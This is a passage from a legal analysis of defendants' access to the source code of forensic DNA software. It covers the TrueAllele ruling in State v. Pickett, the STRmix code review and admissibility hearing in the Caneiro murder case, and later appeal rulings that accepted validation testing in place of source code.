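Adams also needed to compile the code and run it. A reviewer who can run a program can follow one sample through the calculation and examine the parts of the code that handle it, using the design documents as a guide. Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years assumed that someone would read every line from a screen, which Adams had not proposed to do.

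Adams acknowledged that forensic DNA analysis has no formal standard for developing this kind of software. He relied instead on general industry standards, which the International Society for Forensic Genetics had said laboratories could simplify and adapt. His case was somewhat weaker because TrueAllele had not broken any rule of its own field. The FBI-backed guidelines for validating such programs recommend testing but do not require code review.

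### The terms of inspection

Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under a non-disclosure agreement, at a time and place of the company's choosing, with a company representative watching and a video camera running. The expert could not bring a phone or tablet into the room, and had to take notes by hand and surrender them afterwards. The agreement also barred the expert from compiling or running the code.

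In a later offer, prosecutors accepted a court order in place of the private agreement, moved the inspection to their own office, and dropped the inspection fees, the surrender of notes and the presence of the company's lawyers. The parties still disagreed about money and about how the expert could work.

The defence drafted its own protective order. The Innocence Project, which supported Pickett in the appeal, also drew the judges' attention to a model order that the federal court for the Northern District of California publishes for patent cases. The main differences were these:

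| | Prosecution and Cybergenetics | Defence draft | Northern District of California model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People allowed to see the code | An expert with no commercial, research or employment interest in a competing product | Experts with no commercial or employment interest in a competing product, and others who agree to the order's terms | Experts and certain other personnel |
| Copying | Handwritten notes only | Notes, excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report | Printouts of parts of the code |
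| Penalty for a breach | $1 million automatically, even for negligence, with $3 million of insurance required | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations | No provision for financial liability |

Under the defence draft, the expert would still have worked on a stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics, and the parties would have filed everything under seal.

The company's ban on anyone with a research interest in competing products would exclude many of the people best able to judge TrueAllele's statistics, because several of those products came out of universities and public laboratories.

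The appeal judges found the prosecution's terms unworkable. By Perlin's own figures, reading the code by eye would take more than eight years, so the judges concluded that a supervised reading with pen and paper could not be a meaningful review. They quoted two specialists in software litigation who had called handwritten copying of code "burdensome in the extreme", since even programmers never write modern code by hand. Adams had also said that a ban on email would stop him from consulting biologists and statisticians during the inspection.

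The judges also objected to the automatic $1 million liability. The prosecution's terms applied it to any improper handling, "negligently or otherwise", and required the defence to accept the jurisdiction of Pennsylvania's courts. Adams did not believe any expert would sign. New Jersey's association of criminal defence lawyers warned that accepting such liability would give lawyers a conflict of interest with their clients. The judges found no case in which a court had authorised terms this rigid. The California model sets no sum in advance, even though opposing parties in patent litigation are often direct commercial rivals. A judge can punish a breach through contempt proceedings, and a lawyer who leaks code can lose their licence.

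Cybergenetics had a legitimate worry about leaks, since source code is easy to copy and no fine would restore the secret. But by this stage nobody was arguing for complete secrecy. In October 2019 the prosecutor agreed with Arre that the state needed only suitable conditions to protect the company. He also conceded that no independent party had ever examined the code. The court postponed oral argument at least seven times while the lawyers tried and failed to agree on terms.

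### Ghigliotty and the trial judge's refusal

While they negotiated, the Appellate Division decided *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), which concerned BULLETTRAX, a system that makes three-dimensional images of ballistics evidence. The trial judge had ordered a Frye hearing and told prosecutors to produce the system's algorithms. The appeal judges upheld the hearing but set aside the order to produce the algorithms as premature, because the defence had not submitted an expert's statement explaining why it needed them. They left open the possibility that the defence could show that need later.

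Pickett's lawyers argued that Adams's declaration supplied what had been missing. Arre disagreed in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett, Jonathan Ferrara, and William Conyers* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2020). He wrote that BULLETTRAX was new and untested, while TrueAllele had been through validation studies, peer review and many court challenges. He also accepted the prosecution's distinction between algorithms, which Cybergenetics had published, and source code. Since the state was willing to let an expert view the code at the prosecutor's office and take notes, he denied the motion on 23 June 2020.

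His distinction doesn't fit the reason for the earlier decision very well. The judges in Ghigliotty had set the order aside because they had no expert's explanation, and Pickett had provided one. The defence also pointed out that the trial judge in Ghigliotty had used "algorithms" and "source code" interchangeably. Arre did not say whether the offered inspection would let an expert find anything, although the parties had been arguing about this for months.

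### The four-factor test

Judges Fasciale, Rothstadt and Susswein reversed Arre's order on 3 February 2021. Appeal judges normally defer to a trial judge on discovery, but they reviewed the record, including the studies and earlier rulings, for themselves because it concerned new scientific evidence in a criminal case. They also considered themselves bound by the reasoning in Chun, in which the state's highest court had ordered an inspection of breath-test software.

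They held that a defendant is entitled to the source code and related documents under a protective order if three things are true. The state has chosen to use an expert who relies on novel probabilistic genotyping software, the defendant wants the material to challenge the software's reliability at a Frye hearing, and the defendant shows a "particularized need" for it. The related documents include records of testing, design, bug reports, changes and program requirements. To decide whether a defendant has shown the need, a trial judge considers four factors:

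1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering a party to try to produce the material, including how far expert testimony supports the request
2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order
4. any other relevant factors particular to the case

The judges spent most of their analysis on the rational basis. New Jersey recognises three ways to prove general acceptance under Frye: expert testimony, scientific and legal writings, and judicial opinions. The judges found that none of the three showed whether TrueAllele's code correctly implements its method. The testimony for TrueAllele came mainly from Perlin. Adams had explained in detail why he needed the code and the records, which was more than the defence had offered in Ghigliotty.

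The judges counted 36 validation studies since 2009, conducted by Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and was acknowledged in the seventh for his professional guidance. Four of the seven used samples prepared in a laboratory from known DNA, and three used real casework. The judges relied on a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House. PCAST had called for evaluation by scientists who had not developed the method, and for a check on whether the software correctly implements it.

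Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, also warned the judges that a program can be right on every sample in a study and wrong on one that differs slightly, because code often switches to a different procedure when a value crosses a threshold. FST's rule for dropping loci worked this way, so testing the program on one side of the rule's 0.97 threshold could not show how it behaved on the other. Upturn added that the TrueAllele version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited.

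The judges gave little weight to the eighteen courts that had already refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The earliest admissibility ruling was Foley, in Pennsylvania in 2012, when only two published studies existed. Perlin had co-written both, which the Foley court did not mention in its opinion. Later courts cited Foley without examining his co-authorship, and the New Jersey judges called the resulting line of authority a "house of cards". They added that none of the courts had considered whether the code itself did what it was supposed to do.

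This criticism is partly fair, because repeated citations are not independent confirmation if they all go back to the same evidence. But it doesn't apply equally to every case. In *State v. Simmer* (2019), Nebraska's highest court considered and rejected Adams's argument that TrueAllele had not been validated by software-engineering standards. The judges decided that the law did not require approval from computer scientists. They also noted that Perlin had taken no part in ten of the validation studies and was never the sole author of a published one.

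The request was specific enough because it named the materials and limited the code to the version used in the case. The judges thought a protective order could address the risk to Cybergenetics. They left its details to Arre but told him to follow their remarks on damages and inspection, and to keep jurisdiction so he could enforce the order.

### A result with no true value

Under the fourth factor, the judges considered what made this software different. A laboratory can check a breath tester's reading against a driver's blood, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, a point the judges took from a 2014 article by Christopher Steele and David Balding. The judges concluded that the closest substitute for such a check was to examine how the programmers had written the code.

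A small programming error can greatly change the reported ratio. In the earlier one-locus example, the sample shows only allele a, with p = 0.1 and D = 0.5, and the correct ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.0525, or 4.76. The denominator includes the term 2p(1 − p)D(1 − D), which covers people with one copy of a. If a programmer forgets the 2, the denominator falls to 0.03 and the ratio rises to 8.33. Across ten such loci, the program would report 1.6 billion instead of 6 million.

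Both numbers are strong evidence that the DNA is the suspect's. If the suspect did leave the DNA, a validation study that checked only whether contributors score above one would pass the faulty program. A score of 1.6 billion would not look odd to an analyst.

But a person could find this fault without seeing the code, by working out the published formula by hand and comparing the answers. Most of the known STRmix faults came to light through this kind of comparison. The judges did not discuss it as an alternative to reading code, although it does much to make up for the lack of a true value to check against. Steele and Balding had helped to show, also in 2014, that laboratories can test a program's ratio against a theoretical maximum. The comparison is harder for TrueAllele because the program approximates its answer by drawing a very large number of random samples. An outsider would need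 to see its intermediate results, which again requires some access to its workings.

The judges' choice of scientific field also helped Pickett. TrueAllele had strong support within forensic DNA analysis, but the judges decided that it belonged to computer science as well, because the program combines several disciplines, each with its own standards for validation. Computer scientists had told them that nobody could verify such a program without thoroughly examining its code. The judges accepted this, so the defence needed the code to show whether the evidence met the test for admission.

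### The case against the ruling

The Hudson County prosecutor asked the Appellate Division to reconsider on 16 February. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021) summarised the motion's three arguments: testing had revealed the faults in FST and STRmix, the relevant scientists had denounced the PCAST report, and the judges had wrongly disregarded courts that had heard live expert testimony. The judges denied the motion, and prosecutors turned to the New Jersey Supreme Court. The state's Attorney General supported them and developed the same arguments at length in the *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* (22 March 2021).

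The argument about STRmix is the strongest. The appeal judges first wrote that a forced disclosure of the code had revealed the STRmix errors, but much later in the same opinion they conceded that testing had detected the errors first. In a rebuttal attached to the brief, the developers also disputed that an Illinois court had compelled them to disclose anything. They said they had released the code there under a negotiated order and routinely offer it to defence teams under a non-disclosure agreement. These corrections remove one of the two DNA programs that the judges had used as warnings.

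The Attorney General was less convincing about FST. The brief cited an article by STRmix's developers, who knew of no documented case in which a code review had found a fault in forensic software. They called FST's function for dropping loci minor and largely innocuous, and wrote that testing had "rediscovered" it. The word implies an earlier discovery, which Adams had made by reading the code. The brief had better evidence that FST was not worthless. A federal appeals court had upheld the admission of FST results in *United States v. Jones* (2020), after Adams had testified about the function, and a New York oversight committee had found no significant malfunctions.

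The brief noted that the FBI had disagreed with many of the PCAST report's scientific claims and that the Justice Department had said it would not follow the report's recommendations. Both agencies use forensic evidence and have an interest in keeping it admissible. Their disagreement shows that the report was contested, but it is weak evidence that scientists in general had rejected it. The state had a better point about crime laboratories. The Appellate Division discounted studies by police laboratories because those laboratories share an interest in the program's survival, but a laboratory that relies on a program also has good reason to find out whether it works.

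The Attorney General also argued that the Appellate Division had changed the Frye test. New Jersey's highest court had said that general acceptance does not require unanimity or proof that a technique is infallible, and the Attorney General argued that asking for a search for unknown bugs amounted to demanding such proof. But the judges had ordered only an inspection and had not required TrueAllele to be free of errors. Arre could still have admitted the evidence if an expert had found faults that didn't matter.

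The state also made a procedural complaint, because Adams had never testified in Pickett's case and nobody had cross-examined him. When prosecutors in Washington State cross-examined him in *State v. Fair*, he admitted that he had no experience in statistics, mathematics or biology. As a fallback, the state asked for a new hearing where both experts could testify about the code. The Appellate Division had already addressed this request. It considered the written declarations detailed enough and noted that prosecutors had never asked Arre for live testimony on the point. Adams's limited background matters more to whether the statistical model is sound than to whether the code follows its specification.

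Prosecutors could also fairly ask why neither Adams nor anyone else had tested TrueAllele for Pickett, since Cybergenetics let defendants do so for free. A test might have produced an odd result and given the reviewer a place to start in the code. The Attorney General noted that even with open-source DNA programs, people had found the faults by testing first and looking at the code afterwards.

Defendants use TrueAllele too. In 2020 Georgia's highest court granted a new trial to a man named Gates after TrueAllele excluded him as a source of DNA on a belt and a necktie from a 1977 homicide. The company says that innocence and post-conviction groups have used the program in almost 50 cases, and that the Legal Aid Society, which supported Pickett's request, has used it in more than 20. If New Jersey excluded TrueAllele, Ferrara would lose a result that helped him. The appeal judges had written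 in a footnote that prosecutors would need the code just as much if a defendant offered the results. That treats both sides the same, but it means that an innocent defendant's evidence could also depend on whether a company agrees to open its code.

### What happened afterwards

Arre's court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, according to Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, the company's list of disputes over its code. Three days later the New Jersey Supreme Court put the case on hold so that prosecutors could ask for permission to appeal. The list's last entry for Pickett is that request, dated 22 March 2021, although the list includes a February 2026 ruling in a Georgia case.

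No reliable published account establishes whether the Supreme Court then agreed to hear the appeal, whether Adams inspected the code, whether the Frye hearing resumed, or whether a jury convicted or acquitted Pickett. The court's files may hold the answers, but the published record of the case provides no evidence about whether a review of TrueAllele would find serious errors.

The ruling still appears to stand. In March 2025, Lemieux cited its description of DNA software in the Caneiro murder case without noting any reversal.

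Cybergenetics' own list also contradicts the Attorney General's claim that courts faced with challenges to TrueAllele had "universally rejected" the need for source code. It records that a trial court in Fairfax County, Virginia, ordered production of the code in August 2019 and issued a protective order in December 2020. Prosecutors there had not filed a motion to block the request. Soon after the Pickett ruling, a federal judge in Pennsylvania also ordered access in Ellis.

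### How far the ruling reaches

Within a month of the Pickett ruling, the Attorney General reported, a defence lawyer had cited it twice in a child pornography case while seeking information about software that police had used to download files from a peer-to-peer network. The lawyer read the ruling as entitling the defence to examine "all relevant case materials". The Attorney General responded that it covered TrueAllele alone. The holding applies to novel probabilistic genotyping software in general and does not address other kinds of program, so neither reading is accurate. Another New Jersey judge could apply its reasoning to different software, but would have to justify doing so.

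The word "novel" also limits the right. The judges ordered the inspection because no New Jersey court had yet found TrueAllele reliable. They did not say whether a defendant could still demand the code after a court had found the program reliable, and prosecutors would have a good argument that a program accepted in several cases is no longer novel.

The Appellate Division is an intermediate court, so the New Jersey Supreme Court can overrule it. In *State v. Olenowski* (2023), the New Jersey Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in criminal cases with an approach close to Daubert's. The argument that a judge cannot assess reliability without the code could still apply under the new test. The argument from acceptance among computer scientists has less force, because a judge may now find a program reliable on other grounds.

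The right applies before trial, so that a defendant can challenge the evidence at a reliability hearing. One group supporting Pickett argued that the source code was a statement by a witness, and that keeping it secret violated his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. The judges declined to decide this because the case had not reached trial.

A defendant must also support a request for access with evidence. Pickett had the support of a public defender's office and an expert who had already reviewed two similar programs under court orders. Few experts have that experience, partly because companies so rarely allow such reviews. A defendant who merely asserts that software has bugs would be in the same position as the defendant in Ghigliotty.

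The order was also directed at the state, which did not own the code, so the test refers to ordering a party to "attempt to produce" the material. In practice, Cybergenetics was under pressure to cooperate because the prosecution needed Perlin's testimony. If the company refused, Arre could exclude the TrueAllele results, as the trial judge in Chubbs had done.

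## 2021 to 2025: inspection in practice and the Caneiro hearing

### Ellis: a subpoena to the company

Three weeks after Pickett, Judge Donetta Ambrose of the federal court in western Pennsylvania followed it in the case of Lafon Ellis. Ellis's lawyers had subpoenaed Cybergenetics for material that included TrueAllele's source code, and prosecutors had asked the court to quash the subpoena. In January 2021 Ambrose had granted part of their motion but postponed her decision on the code, telling prosecutors to report the conditions under which the company would disclose it. They answered that Cybergenetics was not willing to disclose the code, but attached a protective order with terms the company had complied with before.

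Ambrose let the request for the code stand in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Memorandum Order* (2021), dated 26 February. She wrote that the DNA evidence was plainly central to the case against Ellis, and that she found Pickett persuasive, though not binding. She also said she had considered the factors in Nixon, the Supreme Court's test for subpoenas. The order is barely two pages long and does not explain how code the defence had never seen could meet Nixon's requirement that the requested items be admissible, which is usually the hardest part of the test for a defendant.

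Ambrose gave the two sides until 12 March to agree on where and how Cybergenetics would produce the code and what protections would apply. Her order therefore gave Ellis access without deciding whether an expert could compile and run the program, the question that had stalled the Pickett negotiations. The case ended in a guilty plea, so no jury weighed TrueAllele's result against an expert's criticism of the code. The New Jersey murder case against Paul Caneiro, which involved STRmix, left a much fuller record of how a defence team used its access and how a judge assessed the result.

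### Olenowski

Caneiro's experts were still writing their reports in February 2023, when the New Jersey Supreme Court replaced the Frye test with a Daubert-like one in *State v. Olenowski*. The case concerned drug recognition experts, police officers who follow a twelve-step protocol to judge whether a driver has taken drugs. Later that year the court applied the new test to the protocol and accepted it.

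New Jersey judges now weigh general acceptance together with the other Daubert factors, and must also find that the witness applied the method reliably in the case. Lemieux, who presided over the Caneiro hearing, wrote that this change dramatically shifted the focus of the expert reports.

In the second Olenowski ruling, the justices admitted the drug protocol even though seven limitations kept researchers from fully reproducing it in a laboratory. They also held that the lack of a definite error rate does not always rule a method out. That holding helped the prosecution in Caneiro, because nobody can state a single error rate for a program whose output is a likelihood ratio.

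### Two versions of STRmix

In November 2018 emergency crews responded to a fire at a house in Colts Neck, New Jersey, and found the bodies of Caneiro's brother Keith, Keith's wife Jennifer and their two children. Another fire had broken out that day at Caneiro's home. Prosecutors charged Caneiro with the four murders. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, analysed thirteen items for the prosecution with STRmix version 2.5.11, and the State Police laboratory later analysed two samples with version 2.8.0.

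Caneiro's lawyers got the code without the long fight that Pickett's had faced. In May 2022 the trial judge granted a hearing on STRmix and told the parties to draft a protective order, and by 15 August they had agreed on one. Defence counsel estimated that the review would take one day, but Nathan Adams, the systems engineer who had been Pickett's expert, spent three days on it that November.

In February 2024, days before the hearing was due to start, the defence asked for a postponement so that it could also cover version 2.8.0. Its experts had prepared only for the older version. The trial judge refused, and the Appellate Division upheld the refusal. The New Jersey Supreme Court reversed both rulings on 22 March and ordered a single hearing on both versions. The trial court signed a new protective order in April, and the defence reviewed the newer code in May.

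Lemieux took over in September 2024, after the defence had repeatedly missed its own deadlines for expert reports. The hearing took twelve days, including closing arguments. Seven experts testified for the state and five for Caneiro, and the parties submitted more than 180 exhibits. On 6 March 2025 Lemieux admitted the results from both versions.

### What the code reviewers could do

Adams had understood from the protective order that he would receive a version of STRmix he could run while reading its code. On the first day, he could not build a working program from the files. He asked for further documents and received them shortly after lunch, but he had no licence file and never got the program to run. He therefore could not confirm that the code he was reading was the code Bode had used. His report, which came almost nine months later, dealt mainly with the supporting documents.

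Adams testified that he had told a local lawyer for ESR, the New Zealand institute that develops and tests STRmix, about the obstacles. Documents apparently from that lawyer contradicted this. Judge Lemieux first called the matter ambiguous, then wrote that the record was "clear" that Adams had not asked for help. That was an overstatement, because by the judge's own account Adams had asked for documents and received them on the first day. A better criticism is that nobody on the defence side told the court about the obstacles. The court had approved the protective order, and the defence had plenty of time to ask it for a second visit.

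The other reviewer was Paul Martin, a computer scientist who examines commercial source code several times a year. When he had trouble with version 2.8.0, he contacted ESR, which solved the problem. He looked at both versions, reading some parts closely and skimming the rest, but ran neither. He testified that he was judging the overall quality of the code, not "bug hunting".

In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, her closing brief for the defence, Lerer (2025) argued that Martin had faced the same limits as Adams. Neither man could step through the code, which means pausing the program at each instruction to see what it does with a sample. Lemieux found that only the scope of Martin's engagement had limited him. Martin's testimony leaves some doubt about this, because he said he did not think he was permitted or asked to go deeper.

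Neither reviewer found a bug, as the defence conceded. Martin called the code "quite good" and professionally written, but he found that version 2.5.11 lacked SafeMath, a function in the newer version that checks whether a number fits in the memory set aside for it. The Alcotest's overflow was a related kind of mistake. Martin also saw no unit tests (separate checks of small pieces of a program) in the older version and too few in the newer one.

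Adams refused paid work reviewing version 2.8.0. According to Lerer, Adams testified that people cite four or five past reviews of STRmix as evidence that it is reliable, although he had done most or all of them himself under restrictions that made them ineffective. Protective orders and the threat of lawsuits from ESR kept him from correcting the record. At the hearing he implied that he had seen flaws in earlier reviews but could not describe them, and Lemieux counted this against his credibility. A judge can hardly rely on flaws that a witness won't name, but protective orders like these make every reviewer start from nothing, including one who has reviewed the software before.

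One earlier review had a visible result. Adams had complained that STRmix had no requirements document, a statement of what the program must do, so its co-developer John Buckleton wrote one, which required him to read the source code. A document written that way helps a reviewer navigate the code, but it is a weak check on the code because it can repeat the code's mistakes.

### Code review and independent verification

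The defence mainly argued that no review of this kind could establish that STRmix was reliable. An adversarial code review is an inspection by one side's expert, usually of a finished program and within the limits of a court order and a budget. Independent verification and validation covers the whole development process, with people outside the development team checking the requirements, design and code against each other. They test the parts separately, then in combination, then as a complete system, and document each test so that others can trace it to a requirement.

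The engineering standard IEEE 1012 sets out how to test software, with four levels based on how much harm a failure could cause. At the highest level, the testers must be independent: they must be different people from the programmers, answer to different managers, and have a budget controlled by someone outside the development organisation. Adams placed STRmix at the highest level because a wrong result could cost someone their liberty. Buckleton put it between the third and fourth levels but said that the standard was voluntary. All three of the defence's software experts concluded that neither version complied, although Adams acknowledged that STRmix came closer than any other program of its type.

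Lemieux declined to require compliance. Like the judges in Pickett, he accepted that computer science was a relevant field alongside forensic DNA analysis, but he looked for the software standards that the DNA community had adopted. The main standards require laboratories to test the program on samples of known composition, and none requires an outside review of the code. In 2016 a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics said it did not consider reading source code "a useful fact-finding measure in a legal setting". It added that if the legal system requests the code, developers should still make it available, with protection for their commercial interests. The commission's chair, Michael Coble, testified for the state.

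Lemieux also reasoned that STRmix differs from an autopilot or a reactor control because its failure harms nobody until an analyst, two lawyers and a jury have considered the result. This is less convincing, since people can correct only the errors they notice. Lerer gave the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose human operators did not understand its warnings, with catastrophic results. Jurors are in a worse position than those operators, because nothing warns them when a plausible ratio is inflated.

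His account of verification is also hard to accept. He wrote that it "has nothing to do with the reliable functionality of a program" and only determines whether customers got the product they asked for. The textbook he relied on, Ian Sommerville's *Software Engineering*, defines verification as checking that software meets its stated requirements, and treats meeting customers' expectations as part of validation. If a program is required to calculate a published formula, verification checks that it does so correctly.

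Buckleton testified for the state that a separate team at ESR repeats STRmix's calculations in parallel, without consulting the programmers, until it finds a result it cannot reproduce. Lerer objected that ESR develops, tests and sells the program, and that ESR had refused to explain its relationship with the two other organisations that helped build it. Adams and Martin doubted Buckleton's claim that tests had covered 85 percent of the code. Lemieux noted that Martin had no data to contradict the figure, but the state had the burden of proof, and Adams and Martin said ESR could easily have documented it.

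### Peer review

More than a hundred peer-reviewed articles deal with some aspect of STRmix. At least one of its three main developers co-wrote 95 of them, and 17 had no developer as an author. The judges in Pickett had given little weight to studies that TrueAllele's creator co-wrote. Lemieux did not see developer authorship as a problem, because journals send articles to anonymous reviewers who have no stake in the program.

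In its closing brief, the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025) argued that independent groups had not been eager to analyse so much data, and asked, "If not them, then who?" That is a fair practical point. Lerer identified a different limit in peer review, which is that an article's reviewers see the model and the results but not the code.

Lemieux answered that programmers rarely publish code for formal peer review, so other kinds of scrutiny can take its place, including debugging, testing by people other than the programmers, and adversarial code review. On this view, Martin's inspection was a form of peer review that STRmix had passed. This is generous to the inspection, because Lemieux said elsewhere that it had produced mostly "superficial impressions".

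### Error rates

Lemieux cited two sets of tests on samples of known composition. A 2021 study by Riman and colleagues found that 1.35 percent of comparisons with non-contributors gave a ratio above one, and 2.07 percent of true contributors got a ratio below one. In the FBI laboratory's tests, the figures were 0.1 percent and 6.1 percent. The rate for non-contributors rose to 1.7 percent when analysts entered one contributor too many.

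The defence called every such result an error. Lemieux disagreed, and he was right on this point. Unrelated people share alleles, so a correct calculation will sometimes favour someone who did not contribute DNA to the sample. The calculation should be judged by whether this happens at the expected rate. Coble's rule was that about one non-contributor in x should get a ratio above x. Strictly, one in x is the upper limit, because the ratios of all non-contributors, including the zeros, average exactly one if the calculation is correct.

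The earlier one-locus example, with p = 0.1 and D = 0.5, shows why. The last column gives the ratios from the faulty program that leaves out the factor of 2.

| Non-contributor's alleles | Share of people | Correct ratio | Ratio with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a | 1% | 14.3 | 25 |
| One copy of a | 18% | 4.76 | 8.33 |
| No copy of a | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Average over everyone | | 1 | 1.75 |

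An average of 1.75 would reveal the fault, but only if the tester calculates it. The share of non-contributors who score above one is 19 percent in both columns, so a tester who checked only that share would miss the fault.

The fault is much harder to detect in a strong profile. With ten loci like this one, a person must carry allele a at every locus to score above zero, and only about one person in 16 million does. The 31-laboratory study that Lemieux relied on compared mixtures with about 20 million non-contributors, which might include one such person. With three loci, one person in 146 would score above zero and the average score would be 5.4, so the same number of tests would easily reveal the fault. Buckleton testified to more than 9 billion tests on non-contributors, of which he had published just over 100 million. How much these tests prove about the code depends on how many there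 were, which samples the testers used, and what they calculated from the results.

Recalculation is a more direct check. Steven Myers, a criminalist at the California Department of Justice, found three of STRmix's known faults by repeating its calculations in a spreadsheet. Lemieux concluded that anyone could check any STRmix result this way, because the program writes out its steps. Lerer cited Buckleton's own testimony that there are too many calculations for a person to check. Both claims can be true if a person can repeat the most important steps but not the vast number of random trials behind them.

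Using conventional methods, the State Police had found DNA from one of the victims on a pair of jeans from Caneiro's home. Bode's STRmix analysis of two spots on the same jeans agreed, with likelihood ratios of 470 sextillion and 2.1 septillion. Lemieux found it hard to imagine a better demonstration of STRmix's reliability. But an analyst could interpret these samples without STRmix, so the agreement is little evidence of how the program handles the faint, complex mixtures that laboratories need it for.

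### Acceptance and the samples in the case

The easiest question in the ruling was whether forensic scientists generally accepted STRmix. By November 2024, 89 laboratory systems in the United States were using it, and even Adams agreed that the field viewed it favourably. Lemieux also gave weight to the many courts that had admitted it. He distinguished *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), in which a federal judge in California excluded a STRmix result because the sample probably held DNA from six people, more than the program could reliably handle. Most of Bode's samples in Caneiro had two contributors.

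The harder issue was that the people in these mixtures might be related. Relatives share many alleles, so a program may wrongly support including the brother or child of a real contributor. Keith Inman, a forensic scientist who testified for the defence, would not have calculated a ratio for such samples. Buckleton replied that STRmix can take a relationship into account and has no difficulty with two related contributors. Lemieux left the remaining doubts to be raised in cross-examination before the jury.

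### An unfinished review as evidence

Lemieux acknowledged that passing a code review does not prove a program reliable, and that the state had to prove its case regardless of what the defence's experts failed to show. But the incomplete reviews helped the state. Lemieux dismissed the experts' belief in undetected faults as speculation because they had found none, and he quoted Martin's praise of the code several times. A defendant who obtains access but makes limited use of it may end up worse off than one who can still object that the code is secret.

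Lerer argued that it does not matter whose fault the review's limits were. She was right about its value as evidence about the software, because if nobody ran the program with its code open, the review cannot show how the program behaves when it runs. But she went too far in claiming that only independent verification and validation can show that such a program is reliable. According to Adams, no program of this type complies with IEEE 1012, so Lerer's rule would exclude them all. It would also disregard the testing and recalculation that had found faults in STRmix.

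Her point about money is stronger. Verification and validation can account for up to half the cost of building software, and the public defender's office could not spend nearly that much on one case. Martin said he would have been happy to do more, and his firm would have been willing to do the work if ESR had paid for it. The protective orders gave Caneiro's experts the code, but the defence still had to pay for every hour they spent on it.

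Inman's experience shows that a lone expert could not properly check the test data on the court's timetable. The State Police gave him the data behind their validation study in May or June 2024. Five or six analysts had worked on that study for two to three years, which he estimated took thousands of hours. By December he had reached no conclusions and wanted about six more months. He never received Bode's data. The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office used his testimony to show how thoroughly the laboratory had tested STRmix. Lemieux gave Inman's opinions only moderate weight because Inman had not finished his review.

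The defence was also short of experts with the right combination of skills. Adams was the only one trained to use STRmix. Martin knew software but had no experience of DNA analysis. Mats Heimdahl, who heads a university computer science department and had supported Pickett's appeal, criticised the documents without examining the program in any depth. Cross-examination revealed that he had taken claims about past errors from newspaper reports without checking them, and that some were inaccurate. Buckleton could answer questions on the mathematics, the code and the laboratory work, and Lemieux gave Buckleton's opinions significant weight.

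The defence caused some of these problems itself. It had asked for very little time with the code, and a statistician it retained never produced a report. A better-organised team could have gone back and asked for a working copy of version 2.5.11, then had Martin run both programs on the samples in the case. That would have taken far less work than full verification and would have answered the complaint that nobody had watched STRmix process Caneiro's evidence.

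### The trial

Caneiro's trial opened in January 2026, and the prosecution had a good deal of evidence besides the STRmix results. Court TV reported testimony that matched seven fired casings and an unfired round to a pistol police seized from his home. According to A&E, investigators also linked blood on a knife from the Colts Neck house to bloody clothing in his basement.

The jury convicted Caneiro of all four murders on 13 February (CBS News, *Paul Caneiro found guilty of murder in New Jersey trial*). He challenged the verdict, blaming the judge and the prosecutors, according to Court TV's *Paul Caneiro blames guilty verdict on ‘hostile’ and ‘frustrated’ judge* (2026). A judge denied him a new trial on 23 April and set his sentencing for 19 May, according to a news report reposted by Ubirata Online (2026). Lemieux gave him four life sentences without parole. CBS News reported that he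 had 45 days to appeal. An appeal would let his lawyers ask the Appellate Division to review the STRmix ruling.

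## 2021 to 2026: appeal courts that accept testing instead of source code

In Caneiro, the defence had read the STRmix code before the judge admitted the results, but appeal courts outside New Jersey have upheld the use of results from programs whose code the defence never saw. They reason that tests on samples of known composition can show whether a program works. The Third Circuit gave the fullest statement of this view in Anderson, decided on 26 March 2026. Three earlier rulings also support it, although they decided less about source code than their outcomes suggest.

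### Gissantaner, Wakefield and Harvin

In March 2021, a month after Pickett, the Sixth Circuit overturned a Michigan judge's decision to exclude a STRmix result. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. STRmix attributed about 7 percent of the DNA on it, the equivalent of eight or nine cells, to a third contributor, and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favor of Gissantaner being a contributor. Sutton (2021), writing for the court in *United States v. Gissantaner*, reasoned that STRmix is testable because a laboratory can mix known people's DNA and check whether the program identifies them. The court also held that peer-reviewed studies count even if the developers wrote them, and that doubts among computer scientists do not rule out general acceptance. But Gissantaner's lawyers had not objected to their level of access to the source code, so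 the court did not decide whether a defendant needs it.

New York's highest court faced a request for source code in *People v Wakefield*. A jury had convicted John Wakefield of strangling a man. The state laboratory could use only 4 of 15 loci in the DNA from the back of the victim's shirt collar, and it calculated a statistic of 1 in 1,088. TrueAllele, a program that also uses peaks too small for the laboratory's method, gave a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) found the program generally accepted, citing about 25 validation studies, approval by the state's forensic science commission and NIST's use of it.

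The court refused the code mainly because New York's discovery statute at the time did not cover proprietary material that prosecutors did not possess, and because Wakefield's lawyers never filed a motion showing a particular need for it. The judges added that his arguments concerned whether the code "performed accurately and as intended", while a Frye hearing is about whether scientists accept the method. The case is a weaker precedent against disclosure than it first appears, because New York has since replaced the statute and a better-prepared defendant could file such a motion.

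Wakefield also relied on the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The judges agreed that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, meaning it counted as a witness's statement, because Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. Wakefield's lawyers argued that because the program draws its own inferences, the source code was the real witness and its creator, Mark Perlin, was only a stand-in. DiFiore answered that code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined", and noted that people had chosen the program's settings and that Perlin had testified.

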